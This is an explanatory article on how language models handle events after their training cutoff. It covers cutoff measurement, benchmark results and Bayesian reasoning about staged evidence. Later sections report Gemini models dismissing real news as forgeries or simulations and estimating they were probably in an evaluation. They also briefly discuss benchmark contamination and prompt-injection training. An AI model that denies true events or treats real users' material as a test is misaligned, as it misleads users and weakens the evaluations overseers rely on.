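# How large language models handle events outside their training data and evidence that contradicts what they learned

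## What it means for something to lie outside a model's training data

In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, OpenAI's ChatGPT answered a question about the raid by flatly denying that it had happened, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). That version's training data ended in September 2024.

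ChatGPT and similar assistants run on large language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the network on an enormous collection of documents. The collection stops at some date, but people use the model for months or years afterwards. In that time, new events happen, facts go out of date, and users bring problems that no document in the collection contains.

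### How a model learns from text

Developers first split every document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error, according to lecture slides from Vassar (2025). Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is the word that comes next in the document. Developers call this stage pre-training.

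The error measure is the cross-entropy loss. As *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains, pre-training looks for weights that make the average of this error over the training text small. For a training text of N tokens, the average is:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_w(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here w stands for the weights, tᵢ for the token at position i, and P for the probability that the model gives to that token after reading the ones before it. The loss is minus the average log probability that the model gave to the tokens that came next. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is about 0.1 (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. The loss never reaches zero on ordinary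 text, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a particle-physics paper that uses the same objective, divides the loss into the entropy of the data, which no model can get below, and the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

To close that gap, a model has to learn grammar and often facts as well. It can't assign a high probability to "Oslo" after "The capital of Norway is" unless something in its weights connects Norway with Oslo. *PretrainRL* (2026) makes the general point that a model has to absorb syntax, meaning and factual knowledge from text to predict it well.

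However, the loss has no term for whether a statement is true or current. For any opening, it is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation followed that opening in the training text. Suppose the words "the newest iPhone is the" occur a hundred times, followed seventy times by the name of one phone and thirty times by the name of its successor. The loss is lowest when the model gives the older phone a probability of 70%. A date at the top of an article can shift the prediction, but only if the model has learned to use it. *PretrainRL* identifies this uneven frequency of facts as a primary source of hallucination, the fluent statement of false information.

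The loss is also an average over the training text only. A prediction about a sentence outside that text adds nothing to the loss, so training never corrects it directly. The network still returns probabilities for that sentence, as it does for any input. These probabilities come from generalisation, which may be good or bad, and the network doesn't return a blank when the training text contained nothing relevant.

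### What the weights hold and what arrives with the question

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its trained weights alone, without a supplied document. It doesn't change while the model is in use. To answer a question, the software runs the network, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. None of these steps changes the weights, so correcting the model in one conversation doesn't alter the weights it uses in the next.

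Developers could keep training a model on new text after release, but they mostly don't. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) write in *LLMLagBench* that continued training is often impractical for a large model and risks catastrophic forgetting, where new data damages what the model learned earlier. Customers also want a product that behaves the same from week to week. According to *Models overview*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, every Claude model identifier refers to a pinned snapshot.

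Anything newer has to reach the model through the context, the text it receives at the time of use. The context includes the question, any documents the user attaches, and search results. In retrieval, software searches the web or a document store and adds passages to the context before the model answers. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so after a search an answer could come from either the weights or the context, and the two may conflict.

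The context also includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that developers put before the conversation and users never see. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) cites a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app stated that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, when the model's own knowledge ended in November 2024. A chatbot given that sentence can name the president correctly even if its weights contain nothing about the inauguration.

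A model's parametric knowledge has two cutoff dates. The stated cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30 April 2026 for the company's most capable model. The effective cutoff is the date after which the model's measured knowledge of events declines, and it can be much earlier. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Pęzik and colleagues placed the drop in accuracy at September 2023, although the stated cutoff was July 2024. Anthropic publishes two dates for this reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran to July 2025, but its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which its knowledge is most extensive, was January 2025.

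A stated cutoff can also be too early. Paleka and colleagues call stated cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee", since developers publish them to warn users about stale answers and don't promise that the training data contains nothing later. A developer's date may cover only pre-training, while people's ratings of the model's answers, collected some months afterwards, add a small amount of newer information to the weights. The only strict upper limit is the model's release date. For events close to the cutoff, the date a researcher used can therefore determine whether an event counts as post-cutoff.

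### Out of distribution, for a classifier and for a language model

The idea of data unlike the training data is older than language models, and its precise definition comes from work on classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input such as a photograph. The idea extends easily to language models. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that the next-token loss closely resembles the loss for classifying images, with the vocabulary in place of the list of labels.

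Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) give the classical definition in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. Training examples come from a distribution Pᵗʳ(X, Y) and test examples from a distribution Pᵗᵉ(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the correct label. The test data is in distribution if the two distributions are equal and out of distribution if they differ, which is called distribution shift. The equality matters because training only minimises the average error on a sample. With enough examples, that average approaches the average error over the distribution the sample came from, but not necessarily over any other distribution.

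The survey distinguishes shift in the inputs from shift in the relation between inputs and labels. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog". In semantic shift, P(Y|X) changes. The survey's example is a fox shown to a classifier that has learned only the labels "dog" and "cat". A simple classifier of that kind will give the fox one of those two labels.

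All of this assumes that somebody can describe the training distribution. That is easy for a few thousand labelled photographs, but nobody outside the developer can do it for a model that learned from much of the web. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its Transparency Hub as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic data from other models. An outsider who writes a new puzzle can't check whether the training data included something very close to it. Even with a full list of the data, they would have to decide what counts as close, since a sentence nobody has written before still consists of familiar words.

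Researchers can avoid this difficulty by training a model on text whose contents they know. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small network of 25 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories in which they expected no spelling mistakes. Typos are therefore out of distribution for that network. When the researchers put a typo into every word, nearly 30% more internal features became active, as counted by a second network that breaks the first one's activity into separate components. They then added typos to MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested much larger models. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. This second experiment is a weaker example of out-of-distribution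 input, because web text is full of typos and the larger models had almost certainly seen plenty of them. The combination of exam questions and bad spelling was probably what made the input unusual.

The term therefore has to be looser for a language model. The training distribution is the mix of texts and tasks used in training, treated as the source of the training examples. Something is out of distribution if that source would be unlikely to produce it, whether because of its facts, the kind of task, or the way it combines familiar parts.

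Researchers can be more confident that an event lies outside a model's training data if it happened after the data was collected, since no document can report an event before it happens. But some questions about later dates can still be answered from older data. When Pęzik and colleagues used a language model to draft questions from news stories, one asked for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They removed questions like this, which anyone could have answered in advance, and kept 1,713 out of roughly 8,400.

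### New facts, changed facts and new kinds of problem

Three sorts of novelty come up in this research, and results for one often get quoted as if they covered the others:

- A new fact is one on which the model has no learned answer. Someone asks a model whose training data ended in April 2026 who won the football World Cup that summer.
- A changed fact is one on which the model has a learned answer that was once right and is now out of date. Someone asks which iPhone is the newest, after Apple has brought out another.
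- A new kind of problem calls for steps, or a combination of steps, that the training text did not show. A family invents a card game over dinner, types in the rules and asks which card to play.

These examples fit the classical categories loosely. The iPhone question most clearly matches a change in P(Y|X), because the same question now has a different correct answer. The World Cup question is more like the fox, because training never paired it with its correct answer. The card game is closest to the dog in the raincoat, because the input looks strange but the standard for a correct answer hasn't changed.

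These cases also require different things from the model. It cannot work out the result of a football match by reasoning, so it has to get the result from the context or decline to answer. A guess can at best name a likely winner. With the card game, the question already contains all the necessary information, but the model may or may not be able to apply rules it has never seen. A changed fact adds a difficulty that the other cases lack, because the weights supply a definite answer that may show no sign of being out of date. Pęzik and colleagues found this with Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. They asked indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model answered from outdated and less protective American standards, with no sign of doubt, although the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024.

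A model may play a newly invented game well but still name last year's phone when asked for the latest one, while a model with more recent training data may play the game badly. A high score on unfamiliar puzzles is therefore very little evidence of how a model will handle today's news, and failures on the news don't show that it can't solve unfamiliar problems.

### How post-training shapes what a model writes about the limits of its knowledge

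Pre-training produces a network that continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that the objective is still next-token prediction, as in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

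Both stages influence what the model writes when it has no learned answer. If the example responses include "I don't know", or the scoring penalises wrong guesses, the model will decline to answer more often. Pęzik and colleagues found large differences among models released in 2025. xAI's Grok-4 declined 6.5% of questions about events before the point where its accuracy dropped and 77.0% of questions about later events. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate rose from 5.9% to 32.2%, so it still attempted about two thirds of the questions about later events. A model's statement about its own cutoff is also a learned output and can be badly wrong. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year before both the developer's date and the measured one.

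Post-training can also teach a model to decline to answer, or to deny that something happened, even when its weights contain relevant information. Paleka and colleagues asked a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a line to the system prompt giving the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco. The researchers can't confirm that later text had leaked into training, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October and the model may have guessed the date. In either case, the model went from denying the meeting to answering correctly after the added line changed its stated cutoff.

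Tests of factual knowledge increasingly count refusals separately from errors. Anthropic, for example, asks its models factual questions without search and marks each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers and slightly more wrong ones than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, so it must have declined less often.

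## Where a model's knowledge ends and how accuracy falls beyond that point

A model's knowledge of events fades over the months or years before its cutoff date, largely because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Newspapers report an election result the same night. Over the next few years, journalists write about the winner's decisions, volunteers update encyclopedia pages, and the result turns up in articles on other subjects. A developer who collects training data a month after the election gets one month of this text, but years of it for the previous election. The older result therefore probably appears in far more documents and has more influence on the weights.

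Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, saw signs that a model's accuracy can fall even for events before its stated cutoff. They tested models on Daily Oracle, a set of 31,510 questions that language models wrote from daily news published between January 2020 and December 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a stated cutoff of April 2024, got 81.2% of the true-or-false questions right for 2020 but 74.4% for 2023. The researchers think the training data contained too little recent news.

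Web crawls add to the problem because even the newest ones contain a lot of old text. Many developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of web pages in repeated batches. A batch from 2023 includes many pages that have not changed for years, and some websites keep old copies of pages that have since changed elsewhere.

### Finding the cutoff from dated versions of a page

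Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured the effect of these old copies. They define the effective cutoff separately for each resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. To measure the match they use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose evenly among ten tokens. If a model trained mostly on the 2019 version of the page about Liverpool, the 2019 wording should give it a lower perplexity than the 2022 wording. The method has four steps:

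1. Collect one version per month, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages.
2. Run the model over the first 512 tokens of every version and record the perplexity.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest.
4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The month at 0 is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

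For three early open models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, the minimum was in March 2020. All three were trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from that month. For RedPajama, whose training data included a copy from March 2023, the minimum was in mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

RedPajama's training data is public, so the researchers could look for the cause by searching it for text resembling their Wikipedia pages. They matched each hit to the closest monthly version of the page, and over 80% of the Wikipedia documents came from versions older than 2023. Developers run deduplication software to remove repeated text, but it missed many of these copies. In one widely used dataset, two copies of the same document survived because they differed only in their spacing. The developers of another dataset, RefinedWeb, removed every page from Wikipedia's own site,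 but Wikipedia text remained on other sites. A model trained only on RefinedWeb best matched Wikipedia from around January 2020, although the crawls ran to February 2023.

The Pile models avoided this because the Pile's makers deliberately included the March 2020 copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested versions of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the number of copies of each version determines the effective cutoff, since the models differed mainly in how many duplicates their training data contained.

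A model with an early effective cutoff can still have learned from later data. RedPajama was trained on the 2023 pages, so its weights may contain both versions of a fact, with the older one favoured. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't release. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so their specific cutoffs are now mainly of historical interest, but the cause remains wherever developers combine many crawls.

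### Finding the cutoff from answers about dated events

Pęzik and colleagues used a method that needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial products. For LLMLagBench, they sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and kept an average of roughly seven questions per week of news. They told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. On 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

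The researchers then put the scores in order of event date and looked for sudden drops with a changepoint algorithm called PELT. It divides the sequence into segments and minimises a total cost, which in general form is:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K+1} C(\text{segment}_k) + \beta K$$

C measures how badly a single average fits the scores in a segment, K is the number of changepoints, and β is the penalty for each one. The algorithm could always improve the fit by cutting the sequence into tiny pieces, so the penalty requires each cut to improve it by more than β. The user doesn't have to set the number of changepoints in advance.

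Many models had more than one knowledge cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but not the first, which came almost two years earlier. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may come from separate phases of training, such as a large first phase that ended in early 2023, followed by smaller updates.

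The dates in their results give some reason to doubt this. Eleven of the 35 models, from nine different developers, have their first changepoint on 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training in the same fortnight. A shared cause seems more plausible, such as a change in the available web text or a run of harder questions starting that month. Dai and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in Daily Oracle, where accuracy began to fall faster for all models around September 2021. They suggest that common datasets contain too much text from before that date, and that more websites have blocked crawlers since the rise of ChatGPT.

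The gap between stated and measured cutoffs varies a lot. Google gives January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the last changepoint is in June 2024. Meta gives December 2023 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the changepoints are in February and September 2023. On another benchmark, FinDendro, Llama's accuracy falls to chance long before its stated cutoff. For xAI's Grok-3, the stated and measured dates are a month apart.

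After the last changepoint, models differ greatly in how often they refuse to answer. Gemma 3 4B refused only 13% of questions about later events and averaged 0.14 out of 2, so nearly all of its attempts must have been wrong. Gemma 3 27B refused 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99%. A user who asks about a later event would therefore usually get a false answer from Gemma 3 4B and a refusal from Gemini 2.5 Flash, though both lack the facts.

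Refusals also make the measured date less certain. A refusal earns no credit even if the weights contain the answer, as may have happened when GPT-4o denied that Biden had met Xi in 2023. A changepoint can therefore mark where post-training taught the model to stop answering rather than where its knowledge ends. Lucky guesses or grading mistakes cause small errors in the other direction. They gave one model that had continued training and kept attempting answers full marks on 7.9% of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, which is too few to hide the drop in accuracy.

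### How far accuracy falls

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models claims to judge as true or false, with "Unknown" as a permitted answer. GPT-4o's macro F1, which averages its scores on true and false claims with equal weight, fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from 2025. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect judgement, fell from 0.405 to −0.022, so its verdicts on the 2025 claims were no better than guessing. Its "Unknown" answers rose from 7.53% to 29.00%, but it still gave a verdict on about seven in ten of the 2025 claims.

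The decline in Daily Oracle was smoother. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell from 64.68% at the start of 2020 to 50.74% at the end of 2024 on true-or-false questions, and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice questions. These are losses of about 14 and 7 percentage points, which Dai and colleagues report as relative drops of 21.55% and 11.33%. The true-or-false average ends close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the multiple-choice average stays well above chance, which is 25%. The researchers count refusals as wrong answers, so a model that refuses often can score below chance. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B got only 36.0% on the true-or-false questions for 2024.

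Accuracy doesn't always fall faster after the cutoff. In relative terms, GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 4.23% a year before its cutoff and 18.54% a year after it. On true-or-false questions, it fell faster before the cutoff (5.83% a year) than after it (1.96%). By then its accuracy on these questions was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall further.

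### Prediction error on newer text

Before researchers tested models' answers about later events, they measured how well models predicted later text. According to Dai and colleagues, *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou and colleagues, 2021) found that the perplexity of Transformer-XL, an early language model, rose on text from after its training period. Dai and colleagues caution that higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean worse performance on a task.

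The current measurement of this kind comes from Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*. They ran 80 base models, which have had pre-training but haven't become assistants, on 7,000 texts from July 2026. A model's probabilities determine how far a program could compress a text without losing anything, because likely tokens need fewer bits. The compression rate is the ideal compressed size as a percentage of the original:

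$$\text{CR} = 100 \cdot \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{8 \, n_{\text{bytes}}}$$

The numerator is the usual loss, summed over the text and expressed in bits. The denominator counts bytes, so models that split text into different tokens can be compared. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the best overall rate, at 6.00%, with 7.46% on news and 3.16% on C++ code. Across all 80 models, the rate falls as size increases, and Tan and colleagues fit it as 3.200 P^(−0.290) + 5.328, where P is the number of weights in billions. This gives about 8.5% for a model with one billion weights and 7.0% for one with ten billion.

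Tan and colleagues report these figures for new text only, without comparing them with text from before each model's cutoff, so the figures don't measure a decline. Llama 2 13B, from 2023, compressed the July 2026 news to 7.99%, slightly better than the 8.25% of Qwen3.5 35B, a larger model from February 2026. Qwen3.5 did clearly better on computer science papers, at 6.52% against 7.79%. If recent training data mattered most for predicting recent news, Llama 2 should have done much worse than Qwen3.5 on the news. Most of a news article is probably ordinary English that changes little in three years. A new minister's name takes many bits to encode the first time, but far fewer afterwards because it is already in the context. A model can therefore predict news text well even if its training data didn't cover the events reported.

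### Missing facts or different questions

A fall in accuracy after the cutoff may not come only from missing facts, because the questions before and after it are always different. In Daily Oracle, the task changes too. The model may have read the outcome of an event before the cutoff and only have to recall it, but it has to forecast the outcome of a later event. A person who had read last year's newspapers would also answer questions about last year more accurately than questions about next year.

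One way to separate the causes is to compare models with different cutoffs on identical questions. Daily Oracle allows a rough version of this, with its multiple-choice accuracy by year:

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
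| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |

GPT-4 scored 10.4 points lower on questions from 2023 than on questions from 2022, and most of 2023 came after its training cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.0 points lower on the same questions, although its training data should have covered the whole year. So about half of GPT-4's drop also appears in a model that could have learned the answers. That half may come from harder questions, thin coverage of recent months, or both. The other half is a reasonable first estimate of what GPT-4 lost by having no data after its cutoff, but the two models differ in many other ways.

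RealFactBench allows the same comparison, since all seven models judged the same older and newer sets of claims. Every model did worse on the newer set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, dropped 8.6 points and GPT-4o dropped 21.3. Harder claims could explain a drop that both models share, but they don't easily explain GPT-4o's additional drop of about 13 points. The newer set may also have had a different mix of claims. Over the full dataset, GPT-4o scored 58.2% on established facts and 49.0% on claims about events, and the latter is almost exactly its score on the newer set. If the newer set contained mostly event claims, part of the drop would come from the type of claim rather than its date.

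Dai and colleagues also gave the models the article from which each question came. Accuracy rose to around 90% for the better models, so missing information accounts for most of the errors. Even then, most models did somewhat worse on later articles. The researchers attribute this to outdated internal representations of language and argue for continued pre-training. The decline could also come from worse questions in later years. Four people checked only 60 of the questions and agreed only modestly with one another (a kappa of 0.26), so the check can't establish that question quality stayed constant over five years.

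Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers got over 80% of Daily Oracle's true-or-false questions right by using clues in the wording. News reports mostly cover things that happened, and questions written from them often contain details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand, which hint at the answer. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. If such clues are stronger in some years than in others, accuracy will change even when the model's knowledge doesn't.

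Using events that Wikipedia's editors considered notable avoids some of this, but it introduces a different selection bias. *TiEBe* (2025) draws on Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events from 2015 to April 2025, for 22 countries and the world as a whole. This allows comparisons between places as well as dates, which matters because two events in the same month can receive very different amounts of coverage. The researchers collected about 21,000 events but could retrieve sources for only 17,370, since many of the cited pages had disappeared or blocked automated copying. Older links are more likely to be broken, so the older events that remain are probably the better documented ones. That would make a model's knowledge of earlier years look stronger than it is, and the later decline look steeper.

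## Why a model can take a real event for fiction

Giving a model an article can make up for missing knowledge, as it did on Daily Oracle, but only if the model treats the article as genuine. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, versions of Google's Gemini treated accurate information about the present as a forgery, a hypothetical scenario or part of a test.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known case comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had access to Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pre-training data ran only through 2024. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it replied that he was trying to trick it. He gave it articles, images and Google Image Search results from 2025. It replied that he had made them with generative AI, and it cited small details in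 the thumbnails and in real Wikipedia entries as signs of forgery.

Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the Google Search tool. When he switched it on, the model searched the web, accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the model as saying it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock". Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt, so the released product may have behaved differently.

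The material was real, so the details the model listed can't have been signs of forgery. But by then the context included the model's own claim that the evidence was fake, which probably made further arguments for forgery more likely.

*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a similar problem with Gemini 3's predecessor. The user who wrote the post had asked for help with a script. The model's reasoning described the 2025 dates in the material as "far in the future" and attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's computer. When the user asked about this, the model replied with an apology for its mistake and then wrote that 3 April 2025 was about a year away.

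### Right answers after reasoning about a hypothetical world

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Google shows users a summary of this text. In November 2025, an AI newsletter writer read these summaries while Gemini 3 edited articles on recent events. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. The summaries described this date as in the future and the newsletter as fiction. They also described OpenAI's GPT-5, which had been on sale since August, as something the model couldn't verify.

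The model then returned ordinary editing suggestions that didn't mention any of this, so the author could have used them without noticing a problem. But according to one summary, the model would concentrate on flow, clarity and internal consistency. Those priorities suit a short story, but they leave out factual accuracy.

Another user reported at the time that Gemini questioned the date in a substantial share of sessions in Cursor, a programming tool, and sometimes questioned the results of web searches as well. By February 2026 this hadn't gone away. A user who regularly switched between models asked Gemini 3 Pro several questions about current affairs, with search available, and published parts of the reasoning summaries:

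- Asked who led the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. Its reasoning had treated the search results as possible satire or an alternate reality, because they carried dates in 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term.
- Asked which language models were at the frontier, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in its reasoning as speculative future products.
- Asked about an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* that the vice president had hosted from the White House, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated. It counted the date in its instructions, 12 February 2026, as further support for this.
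- Asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the system clock was wrong or whether the user wanted a forecast written as news.

The user found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main visible drawback was the time and tokens the model spent building a hypothetical world. Turning on search had resolved the problem in Karpathy's test, but here the model had search results from the start and still treated them as invented.

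Each of these reports comes from a single user. People post conversations because they are strange, so we can't use the reports to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Several also rely on summaries of the model's reasoning, which may leave out qualifications or make a passing thought look like a conclusion. The reports do show that the behaviour existed in more than one version of Gemini and could occur with search switched on.

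### Dates that appear mostly in forecasts and fiction

One proposed explanation is that models learn to associate dates later than their training data with hypothetical writing. In documents collected up to the end of 2024, a page that describes late 2025 as the present is almost always a forecast, a planning exercise or a story. Next-token training teaches a model to continue such pages as their authors did, so it may treat a new page dated late 2025 as hypothetical even when the page comes from a newspaper.

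This fits the reports fairly well. The doubts appeared in both Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 when prompts stated or implied a date after the training data. A reader who made this argument in November asked whether anyone had produced the effect with a prompt that gave no clue to the date. That would be a good test. Another would be to change only the dates in a set of documents and see whether the model's judgement changes. The explanation remains a conjecture until somebody runs such tests on Gemini, although the mechanism follows directly from how pre-training works.

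Every model's training text mentions dates after its cutoff mostly in forecasts and fiction, so this can't be the whole explanation if some models are less prone to the mistake. The user who reported the February cases also worked with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 and described the problem as Gemini's. Other developers may have corrected the tendency in post-training, or something in Gemini's training may have made it stronger.

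### Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931

The effect of unfamiliar dates is easier to see in a model with a much earlier cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Authors writing before 1931 could describe the year 2026 only in forecasts or fiction.

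Talkie's account of 2026 reads like one of those forecasts. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model's output described a Europe with a billion inhabitants, a continent covered in iron railroads, and steamships that take ten days to travel between London and New York. Ocean liners were already crossing the Atlantic in under a week by 1930, so the model was probably reproducing nineteenth-century predictions. Its output also described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but included a warning about remaining hostility in Europe.

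Levine and colleagues also measured how well Talkie predicts descriptions of real events. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", calculated how many bits per byte the model needed to encode each one, and averaged the results by decade. *Uncheatable Eval* reports the same quantity as a compression rate, where one bit per byte equals 12.5%. The average rose after the 1930 cutoff, most clearly for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

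Some later text got into the training data, for instance through modern introductions to old books and wrong publication dates. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could name Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The later text may have made events of the 1930s and 1940s easier to predict, which would help explain why the rise was clearest in the 1950s. Talkie called a second world war unlikely even though its weights contained some information about one.

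Talkie is an extreme case of surprise at later events, but a model can be surprised by a description and still believe it. A description of a moon landing takes many bits to encode partly because it contains names and words the model has rarely or never seen. The model might still accept the description if someone supplied it as a document and asked what had happened. Measuring surprise doesn't test this, so it can't show whether a model with an old cutoff would reject evidence as Gemini did.

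### Training on artificial tests and planted instructions

A second explanation concerns reinforcement learning. Developers often train and test models in artificial settings, such as a simulated office with invented emails. A model that spends much of its training in such settings may learn to treat unusual input as part of an exercise. The AI newsletter's author suspected that Google had trained Gemini 3 too heavily on such evaluations. On this view, nobody at Google removed the habit because it raised the model's test scores.

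The author supported this with the model's own estimates. During a casual coding task that needed no web search, Gemini 3 put the probability that it was in an evaluation at between 10% and 65%. In other conversations it often put the probability that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. These figures are weak evidence because the question suggests that the conversation might be a test, and because a model's statements about its own situation can be badly wrong, as with Grok-4's claim about its cutoff.

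Gemini 3 could also reproduce the canary string of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks. A canary string is a unique code that test makers put in their files so that developers can find them and leave them out of training. Some document containing the code was therefore probably in Gemini 3's training data. However, people also quote the code in ordinary web posts, and these could stay in the data because Google reportedly filters by searching for the contents of tests rather than for the code. Even if the test files themselves were in the data, that would show contamination but little about the settings Google used for reinforcement learning.

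A reader of the February report suggested a third cause, training against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that a model will follow them. Such text may include strange claims about the model's situation, so training a model to resist it might also make the model distrust true but surprising reports. The reader offered this as a guess, and nobody has produced evidence for it. It also doesn't fit Gemini's doubt about the date in the system prompt, because the system prompt comes from the developer and distrust of planted instructions should mainly affect text from outside sources.

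The three causes could also act together. Future dates could make a document look hypothetical, and experience of artificial settings could give the model a reason why someone would show it such a document. Outsiders can test the effect of dates by changing the prompt, but only Google can check what it did in post-training.

### Why more articles may not help

A fairly small suspicion that documents are staged can outweigh apparently strong evidence for an unlikely event. The following example shows this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. The numbers are invented for illustration, and models don't necessarily calculate this way.

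Let E mean that the event happened and D that the supplied documents report it. Suppose that:

- before seeing the documents, the model gives the event a probability of 0.001;
- it gives a probability of 0.05 to the documents being staged, for a test or a trick;
- staged documents would show this particular event with probability 0.1, whether or not it happened;
- genuine documents report the event if it happened and never report it if it didn't.

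If the event happened, the probability of seeing these documents is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955. If it didn't happen, the documents must be staged, and the probability is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Bayes' rule then gives:

$$P(E \mid D) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.955}{0.001 \times 0.955 + 0.999 \times 0.005} \approx 0.16$$

The documents have made the event 160 times more probable, but the model should still conclude that it probably didn't happen. The probability that the documents are staged has risen from 5% to about 84%. Staging was unlikely before the model saw them, but it was still much more likely than the event.

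A second article about the event hardly changes the result, because the suspicion is that all the material was staged together. Other newspapers will report a real event, and the rest of any staged material will probably tell the same story, so a second article is about equally likely in either case. If each article instead had its own separate 5% chance of being staged, two articles would raise the probability of the event to about 97%.

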